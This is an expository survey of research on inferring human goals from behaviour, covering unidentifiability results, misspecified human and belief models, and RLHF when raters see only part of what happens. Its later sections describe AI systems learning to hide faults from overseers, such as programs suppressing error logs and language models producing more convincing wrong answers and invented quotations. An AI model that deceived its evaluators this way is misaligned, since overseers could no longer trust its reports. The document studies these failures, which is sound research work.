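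They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits also yields her policy when the computer runs the planner on the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But a few extra instructions turn that program into any of the degenerate explanations. For the third row, they are "award a point if the action matches the policy" and "take the action with the most points". The degenerate explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation that fits can be.

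Reversing the natural guess adds only two minus signs to the program, one in front of the reward function and one in the planner. So whatever the right explanation is, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Someone could contrive a language with a single symbol for the right explanation, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the simplicity rule still fails when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

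They also argue, but don't prove, that the right explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and that definition would probably solve the problem by itself. They say a reasonable explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate wants from bias, an explanation would need the size of this effect for each product and perhaps for each person. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky tested a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles in 1974, their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

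The claim that the right explanation is longer than the degenerate ones is the least secure part of the case, but the AI has a problem even without it. If they were equally short, the AI still couldn't use simplicity to choose the right explanation over the degenerate ones, or over its own opposite.

Showing the AI more environments doesn't help either, because here it already knows what she would do in every situation. Extra environments can resolve other kinds of ambiguity when the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, her behaviour alone can't rule out a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

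### What people assume about each other

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some too, and it can't learn them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an AI given a few simple assumptions could learn the rest from data.

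One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds a particular pair of tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she may have called because her cards made her likely to win. But she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case, she called because his confidence convinced her that she would lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

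Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she decides. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she is after the money. If she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%, she is after Bob. This test doesn't need any earlier case in which somebody knew what she wanted, but it would be hard to identify which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. It would be easier to watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because observers bring a huge number of normative assumptions to what they see.

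Another natural assumption is that people learn, so their mistakes fade with practice while their goals stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines how much an observer could infer from watching a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can infer only which action she prefers in each state. Her behaviour needn't reveal how she ranks the other actions, which an AI would need to know if her preferred action were unavailable. Assuming she is Boltzmann-rational gives stronger guarantees, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, and a learner usually doesn't.

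This approach doesn't need cases with known goals either, but the person has to find out when she has made a mistake. The manager can learn from complaints about her filters, but she won't discover a mistake about lead if nobody measures it. The next section covers mistakes of this kind, which come from false beliefs.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

Most researchers supply the normative assumptions by writing down a human model. This doesn't require cases with known goals, but the model is bound to be wrong somewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the problem "fundamentally difficult", because psychology can make human models more accurate but can't realistically make them perfect. How much the model's errors matter depends on whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goals.

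Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which procrastination badly skews a program's estimate of what someone wants. Alice has nine days to write a paper, and she relaxes until the last possible day, then writes it. The program is given how tedious she finds the work and has to infer how much she cares about finishing. One version assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days this version assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring. When she finally does the work, it treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started.

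The other version allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give the immediate present too much weight. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. This version does better because somebody thought to include the right weakness, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

A model that is wrong about what someone wants can also predict her behaviour better than one that is nearly right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model with the right goal and the right account of how the task leads to it will be correct every day, but a slight error in that account could bring it below 99%. Choosing the model with the better predictions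 would then mean choosing the one that is wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that the details of how she works would reveal her goal, but they point out that models with a deeper theory don't always predict better. At the time, the best language models treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words and outperformed models built on linguists' theories of grammar.

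Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much using the wrong model of a person's behaviour harms reward inference. Irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier, as long as the program had the correct model of the irrationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because a much larger one is too far away for it to notice. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one.

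In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors in the human model are harmless. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the model predicts for a person with reward function R, and let g(R) be her real behaviour. With unlimited data, the program finds some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R, for example if both have the same best policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens only when the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function. That is, g(R) = f(t(R)), where t turns R into an equivalent reward function, for example by doubling every reward.

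Some quite inaccurate models pass this test. As Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Supervised Reward Inference*, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly identify the best policies if the real person takes the best action more often than any other, even if she doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula. This guarantee doesn't cover the Atari experts at the ledge, who usually make the mistake. This is close to what Christiano told Cannell.

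*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how large the error can be. It shows that for any human model and any set of observations in an environment with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet whose reward function is very far from the one the program infers. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person's behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions that the program happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues don't expect people to be like this.

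Their good news depends on an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If this holds for both the person and the model, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ\* stands for the true reward weights and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D measures the average difference between her real behaviour and the model's predictions, and c is a constant that depends on how strongly the assumption holds. If the engineers halve D, they halve the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simple grids and in a game about landing a spacecraft, with both simulated biases and demonstrations from real people. They admit that the assumption fails in some simple navigation problems.

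This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve human models, but D is hard to measure. It compares the manager's behaviour with what the model predicts for someone with her *true* reward function, so engineers can calculate it only if they already know what she wants. Ordinary predictive accuracy cannot replace it, because every explanation in the table above predicts her behaviour perfectly, including the one that gets her wishes backwards. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside by assuming that the data and the correct human model would determine a single reward function. To find out whether a model is good enough for their guarantee, engineers would need at least some cases in which they already know what the person wants.

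### Learning the mistakes from examples

Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), work going back to 1993 has shown that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Sometimes researchers can treat the reward as known, for instance by assuming that a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They can then use the player's choices to estimate something else.

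Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used known rewards to learn how people go wrong. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and might even delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking in a map and a set of rewards and producing a policy. Once the network has learned how a demonstrator plans, the program can infer the demonstrator's rewards by adjusting the network's reward input until its policy matches what the demonstrator did.

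They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because behaviour that perfectly maximises one reward also perfectly minimises the opposite reward, so the demonstrator could be doing either. They therefore tried two methods with stronger assumptions. In the first, they trained a network to model the demonstrator's planning, using the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In the second, they used no true rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adapted it to the demonstrator.

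The demonstrators were simulated agents, including short-sighted, overconfident and procrastinating ones, on grids of 14 by 14 squares. To score each method, Shah and colleagues had an agent plan with the inferred rewards and measured the percentage of the possible true reward it earned. The average was 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% with the assumption of near-optimality. The same kind of network averaged 79.7% when it simply assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and 67.0% when it assumed a perfect one.

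Learning the biases was therefore better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network itself was a poor planner. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning formula earned 98.1%, against about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. The detailed results in their appendix are more favorable to the learned planners. Across all the demonstrators, the exact formula averaged only 71.9%, because it earned less than 9% with some of those who made random slips.

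The initial training on a perfect planner was the program's only source of information that the demonstrator was any good at getting what it wanted. When the demonstrator was perfect, removing this training made the program better at predicting the demonstrator's moves, but it learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted. It predicted 72% of moves on rearranged grids, compared with 64% with the initial training. But an agent that used its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the possible reward, compared with 88.5%.

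Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using a large collection of behaviour paired with the true rewards behind it. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt to achieve the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object was supposed to go and never picked anything up. The network inferred rewards from these gestures that were good enough to train another robot to do the whole task. That robot covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Imitation methods and adversarial IRL, which had no labelled collection to learn from, made no progress.

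On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method also did at least as well as their known-rewards method with every demonstrator. It worked better when errors were consistent than when they were random. If the arm always reaches for a spot on the wrong side of the table, the network can learn to reverse the error, but random errors destroy information about the goal. A Boltzmann model has more trouble with consistent errors.

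Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, as the collection of tasks grows, their method approaches the best performance that the behaviour allows. They avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by giving the program examples of correct rewards in advance. In their main experiments, the collection covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with the correct reward. The computer could supply these labels because the researchers had written the reward functions. With only 80 tasks and 100 labels for each, performance on the harder robot task fell almost to zero. When the labels didn't cover all the situations a robot might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

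Nobody wrote the water manager's reward function, so someone would have to label her record by hand. Routine work, such as cleaning filters and repairing leaks, would be easiest to label, because most people would agree about what she was trying to do. She could also label her own mistakes after thinking them over, which a later section examines. But the proof applies only if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples. Her approval of a repair she understands and her approval of the disinfectant may look identical in the record. A network trained on the repairs would learn that she approves of things because she wants their consequences, and would interpret her approval of the disinfectant the same way.

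## Inferring goals from people who are wrong about what will happen

If an AI knew that the water manager expected the disinfectant to be safe, it would not mistake her approval for indifference to lead. To know this, it would need a *belief model*, the part of a human model that describes what the person thinks has happened or will happen.

Raters have misjudged real AI systems in much the same way. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which Amodei and colleagues tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. The raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. If the system had had information about what the raters believed they saw, it could have inferred that they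 were approving of grasping.

### Calculating value from her beliefs

To allow for false beliefs, engineers can calculate the values in the Boltzmann formula from what the person believes:

P(a | b, R) ∝ exp(β Q_R(b, a))

Here *b* is what she believes, and Q_R(b, a) is the total reward she expects from action *a* given those beliefs. This version leaves the odds at 50–50 for the driver who wrongly thinks the back streets are closed, no matter how often she takes the motorway.

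The AI will rarely know what she believes, though, and then it has to infer her beliefs and her goal together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for this, following earlier work by Baker and colleagues:

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) ∏ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

The goal is *g*, and *a*, *b* and *s* are the sequences of her actions, her beliefs and the true states. The sum runs over possible sequences of states, and the product runs over time steps. The term P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) makes her actions depend on her beliefs and the goal. The term P(bₜ | sₜ) describes how her beliefs depend on the world, such as how likely she is to notice that a road has reopened. The paper then simplifies this general formula by assuming that its agent always knows the true state, so only the goal and the states remain to be inferred.

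Suppose the program starts with equal odds that the driver thinks the back streets are open or closed, and she never changes her mind. After one trip by motorway, the probability that she dislikes back streets is 63%, compared with 88% when the program assumed that she knew they were open. After ten trips, it falls to 56%, because a driver who thinks the streets are closed takes the motorway every time, while one who thinks they are open but dislikes them takes it 88% of the time. By then the probability that she thinks the streets are closed is 88%, and the program has learned almost nothing about whether she dislikes them.

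It could find out by telling her that the streets have reopened. If she keeps to the motorway, she probably does dislike them.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers ignorance together with inconsistency, which are easy to confuse. The manager who leaves her filters dirty until October may be procrastinating, or she may believe that a filter is clean as long as the water tastes normal. If she is procrastinating, she needs a reminder, but if she has the false belief, she needs to see a dirty filter. A program that allowed for only one of these explanations would attribute the whole delay to it.

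People can also be wrong about how a system responds to their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy et al., 2018) addresses this problem. Suppose the manager opens a valve, sees no change in the pressure and opens it further, because she expects the mains to respond at once. The pressure takes ten minutes to rise and ends up far too high. Someone who assumed that she understood the delay would conclude that she likes high pressure, but given what she expected, her actions were a sensible way to reach moderate pressure. To estimate what she expects, engineers could set her tasks with a known target, such as bringing one pipe to three bar. They could then use the estimate to interpret her other actions, much as Shah and colleagues used known rewards to learn biases. This works only if she misunderstands the other equipment in the same way.

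Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, study people who misjudge what a robot can do. In their example, someone asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb to the good tea leaves and brew them. The robot can't climb ladders, which the person doesn't know. If it had only the request for tea, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. But it can simulate her instructions in a world where it *can* climb, and see how she expected things to end. Her full goal G\* then lies between two limits:

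G_H ⊆ G\* ⊆ T(π_H, I_H, D_H)

G_H is what she asked for. T(π_H, I_H, D_H) is the state she expects her plan π_H to produce, given her beliefs about the starting situation, I_H, and about what the robot can do, D_H. That state includes good tea but also a ladder next to the cupboard, so the robot has to find out which parts matter to her while asking as few questions as possible. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking her whether tea is all she wants would fail, because she would never think to add that the tea should contain water.

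Once the robot knows her goal, it can use a very different plan to reach it. The same reasoning would help with the disinfectant, because the outcome the manager expects includes safe water at the kitchen tap, even though she never asked for it. In both cases the AI has to know what the person believes.

### A hidden fault

False beliefs are more dangerous when the AI learns from people's approval, because it can then learn to cause such beliefs. Suppose an AI writes programs to control the town's chlorine pumps, and the manager compares the programs by reading their logs. Some of the programs have a fault that lets the chlorine run out.

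| Program | What it does | What she sees | Value she believes it has | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Contains the fault and hides the error message | A clean log | 2 | −5 |
| Y | Works, and warns that a sensor is wearing out | The warning | 1 | 1 |
| Z | Contains the same fault and reports it | The error message | −5 | −5 |

If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she prefers X to Y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A standard reward model is fitted on the assumption that she knows what she is choosing, so it matches this figure by giving X a reward 1 higher than Y. Training on that reward then favours programs that hide the fault.

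Now suppose the engineers know that she believed X had no faults. They can then infer from her choices that she values a clean program 1 more than a program with a warning. They can't infer how she values faults, because she never thought she was looking at one. She would choose between X and Y in the same way whether a fault was worth −5 or +50 to her.

Comparisons with program Z supply the missing evidence, because the manager can see Z's fault. She prefers Y to Z about 99.75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 6 in worth. If hiding the fault does no further harm, X is worth the same as Z, and therefore 6 less than Y. The corrected method ranks Y above X, even though the manager still prefers X whenever she sees it.

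To make the correction, the engineers need to know that X has the same fault as Z and that she missed it. If they think she noticed the fault and didn't mind, they will again rank X above Y.

The manager could protect herself by being suspicious of clean logs. If she thinks there is a hidden fault behind a clean log with probability *p*, she values the log at 2 − 7p, so she prefers the honest warning once *p* exceeds one in seven. But she will then also give lower ratings to programs whose logs are clean because the programs work.

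### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when raters see only part of what happens. Let *s* be a complete history of what the AI did and what came of it, and let G(s) be its *return*, the total reward that the person would give it if she knew everything. She sees only *o*, such as a log. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to history *s* after seeing *o*, and her expected return is the average of G over these probabilities. She prefers *o* to *o′* with probability

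σ(β(E_B[G | o] − E_B[G | o′])), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the formula behind the manager's 73%. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw the whole history. Lang and colleagues show that, if a given history always looks the same to her, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good each history *looks* to her, up to an added constant, and training then maximises that.

They define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing the trained policy with one that is truly best for the person. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy looks better to her than the best policy does, and it makes her overestimate its results by more on average. In *overjustification*, the trained policy makes her underestimate its results by less, but it achieves less of what she wants. They give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's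 work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on next steps, but instead spends the whole hour proving that the work got done.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if no policy both looks best and is best. The proof again assumes that each history has a fixed appearance.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on a graphics card. The user sees only a log, and if the assistant suppresses error messages, a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The driver adds 1 to the reward, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 more, and a failure subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further *r*. When attempts succeed more than a third of the time, the best policy is to try with full logging. RLHF instead trains the assistant to suppress errors if the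 user, seeing a log that doesn't mention CUDA, gives a hidden failure a probability below 5 / (5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, RLHF favours honesty only if she is more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

A very suspicious user causes overjustification instead. Suppose attempts succeed only 10% of the time, r is still 1, and her suspicion is 90%. The assistant should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but stopping looks to her like a hidden failure, so she values it at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly because she can see what happened. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail.

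### What a correct belief model leaves open

Lang and colleagues then assume that the engineers know B exactly and build it into the learning. The person's choices still may not determine what she wants. Two return functions lead to the same choices if they differ only by a constant and an element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

The set ker B contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she sees. The set im Γ contains every return function we can produce by giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards over time. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between these sets the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, enough comparisons will determine the best policy.

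In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The engineers can therefore infer from the user's choices only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reward function with a huge bonus for success with errors suppressed, balanced by a penalty for success with full logging, would fit her choices perfectly. An assistant trained on that function would suppress errors even though the engineers' model of her beliefs was correct. A similar example about installing NumPy, a Python package, doesn't have this ambiguity, because the only change to the return function that would leave the user's choices the same can't be written as a sum of rewards for individual states.

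Lang and colleagues also tested the correction on four cases with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three cases, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted an ambiguity in that case. They also constructed an example in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. If comparisons leave an ambiguity, the AI may have to act cautiously or ask questions. A later section covers assistance games in which someone sees only part of the situation.

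They offer some reassurance about small mistakes. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the belief model has size at most ρ, for small enough ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where G̃ is the inferred return function, G is the true one, and Q depends on how close the beliefs come to leaving an ambiguity. Engineers who slightly misjudge how far the manager trusts a clean log will therefore infer slightly wrong values. But if they assume that she knew about the lead pipes when she had never heard of them, they have put a probability near 1 where it should be near 0, and the theorem doesn't cover errors of that size.

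### Beliefs about features

Nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a town's water supply. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, and Lang and Forré respond by describing beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or insecure. Each history ξ has a list of true feature strengths, λ(ξ). When the person looks at an observation *o*, she believes that the strengths are ε(o). She cares about each feature to some degree, given by a list of weights R. Then

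G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R and G_O(o) = ε(o) · R

G is what a history is really worth to her, and G_O is the score she gives to what she sees. Both use the same weights, so engineers who know λ and ε can solve for the weights from her scores and apply those weights to the true features. Lang and Forré mostly assume that she can report her scores as exact numbers, which simplifies the mathematics.

One of their examples resembles the chlorine pumps. A reviewer scores four pieces of code, and the features are a security vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece's true features are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the reviewer misses the vulnerability and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). She sees no vulnerability in the other pieces either, so her scores give no information about the weight she puts on vulnerabilities, and even a reward function that favours them fits her scores perfectly. If she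 also scores a piece in which she does spot a vulnerability, her scores determine all four weights, even though she still misreads the earlier piece.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if a person's scores leave no ambiguity about her goal. This holds if the true features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the feature lists she believed she saw in what she scored. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples needed. In another of their examples, the goal is to write stories for a child. If the child's liking for scary stories is already known to be the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons, three scored stories are enough to find four weights.

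Nobody has a list of the manager's features either, so Lang and Forré ask when engineers could use a substitute. A substitute model *covers* the true one if, for any weights she might have, some weights in the substitute produce the same true returns and the same scores. They prove that a substitute gives the right answer if it covers the true model and is complete. Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so engineers may need more examples to remove that ambiguity.

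Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a large pretrained AI model. This would work if a linear map could translate the AI's internal features into the manager's, both for what happened and for what she thinks happened. The AI would have to represent her mistakes as well as the facts she is mistaken about. Lang and Forré find some encouragement in research on sparse autoencoders, which use linear maps to turn a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to others. Once engineers have chosen a substitute, they can use linear algebra to check whether it is complete, but they would need to know the true model to check whether the substitute covers it.

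### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had real people evaluate a language model's work on two tasks where the researchers could establish the correct answer independently. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned bonuses for accuracy and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

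Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from people's judgements on the same kind of task and the other with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

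| Training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for these questions | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. With the reward model for these questions, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after training, since they used the full three minutes per question in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

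The models' mistakes had become harder to spot. The question-answering models made up quotations before training too, but afterwards the fake quotations were more relevant and the arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, which the model's incorrect programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained with the correct answers as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

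Later work casts doubt on how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for question answering never received the passage. The language model received only the passage's opening during training, which in about 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For programming tasks, the training setup truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

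Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, complete passages and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference, but they didn't test which. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate and realistic, but hadn't mentioned the limit in the original paper.

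The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, but the evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the original training. Much like the manager with the disinfectant, the original reward model lacked access to the facts it needed to score the answers correctly. Training against it made the language model more persuasive but no more accurate. Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say the problem has already appeared in products trained on their users' feedback.

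### Checking a belief model

Engineers can test a belief model by asking the manager what she thinks a program does, or by telling her about a fault and seeing whether she changes her mind. But once she knows about the fault, they can learn from her informed judgement and no longer need to model her ignorance. They need the belief model most for faults that nobody has pointed out to her, perhaps because nobody has noticed them, and for those faults they have no informed judgement to compare it with.

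They could plant faults and measure how often she misses them, which would give them evidence about her blind spots, at least for the kinds of fault they thought to plant. The results may not last, though. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before the AI was trained with the general reward model and 70.2% afterwards. A belief model that was accurate at the start would by the end have badly underestimated how often they were fooled. Engineers would have to keep measuring while training changed the outputs.

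A detector that found faults without relying on the manager would help. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier research had found it almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen's team's own model.

A wrong belief model can also lead an AI to dismiss a sound objection. Suppose the manager rejects a disinfectant because she has heard that it damages pipes. If the AI predicts no damage, it will attribute her objection to a false belief and may conclude that she would approve if she knew better. If the AI's prediction is wrong, acting on that conclusion would damage the pipes. Engineers can check the prediction by testing the disinfectant on a length of old pipe, but when nobody can work out a plan's consequences, they have only the AI's prediction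 to rely on.

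## Outcomes for which the overseer has no concepts

Suppose the AI predicts a plan's consequences correctly and also knows what the water manager believes. It still has to decide how much she would value those consequences, and her past choices may give no guidance. Let her reward function have two features, each worth 1 or 0:

R = w₁ · (looks clean) + w₂ · (is safe)

In every past choice, the water that looked clean was safe and the cloudy water wasn't, so clean water was worth w₁ + w₂ and cloudy water was worth nothing. If her choices show that clean water is worth 10, the weights could be 0 and 10, 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. Another fifty years of similar records would give a more precise estimate of the total, but they wouldn't show how to divide it between appearance and safety.

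Now the AI considers a plan that would produce clear, unsafe water. Its reward is w₁, and the records fit any value of w₁, so the AI's estimate comes from its prior. If the prior treats the weights as independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances v₁ and v₂, the estimate is

E[w₁ | w₁ + w₂ = 10] = 10 · v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

If the variances are equal, the estimate is 5. If v₁ is nine times v₂, the estimate is 9. With an estimate of 5, the AI would prefer this plan to one that delivers safe water but costs 6 more to run, since 10 − 6 is 4. If the manager cares only about safety, the plan the AI prefers is worth nothing to her.

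The AI could ask whether she would rather have clear water that is unsafe or cloudy water that is safe. If she says that clear, unsafe water is worthless, then w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10. But to use these weights, the AI has to work out which plans lead to safe water. Its model of the waterworks may have no variable called "safe", only thousands of concentrations, flow rates and reactions on the walls of pipes. The AI does have many examples of water that she called safe. In all of them, the water was harmless and passed the tests she relies on. The examples therefore fit both "harmless" and "passes the tests" as meanings of "safe", just as her choices fitted many pairs of weights.

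### When the model of the world changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world, which de Blanc calls its *ontology*. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, which she defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan until it knows what its goal means in the new model.

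His solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ turn each new state into a probability distribution over the old ones. The agent can then score new states with U ∘ φ, which means translating them and then scoring the result. To find φ, a computer looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions roughly agree. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold when it starts from an old state and uses the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

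De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. Only the right-hand end received a utility of 1, as most people would expect.

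He describes the method as ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It would also have trouble with the disinfectant. If the manager's old model does not include lead, and water with and without lead gives her the same readings, nothing would make the search translate them differently. It would translate both as "good water", and the AI would give them the same score.

De Blanc also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensations, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because the programmer cares about the outside world, and the agent could manipulate whatever system produces the sensations.

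### What her concepts refer to

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth finds the same difficulty in learning human values. People care mostly about *latent variables*, which are things they infer rather than sense directly. A person senses light, infers a smiling friend, and cares whether the friend is happy. She wants the friend to *be* happy, which is different from wanting to believe it, so an AI that helps her should go by the variable's true value rather than her estimate. But the variable is part of her model of the world and may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

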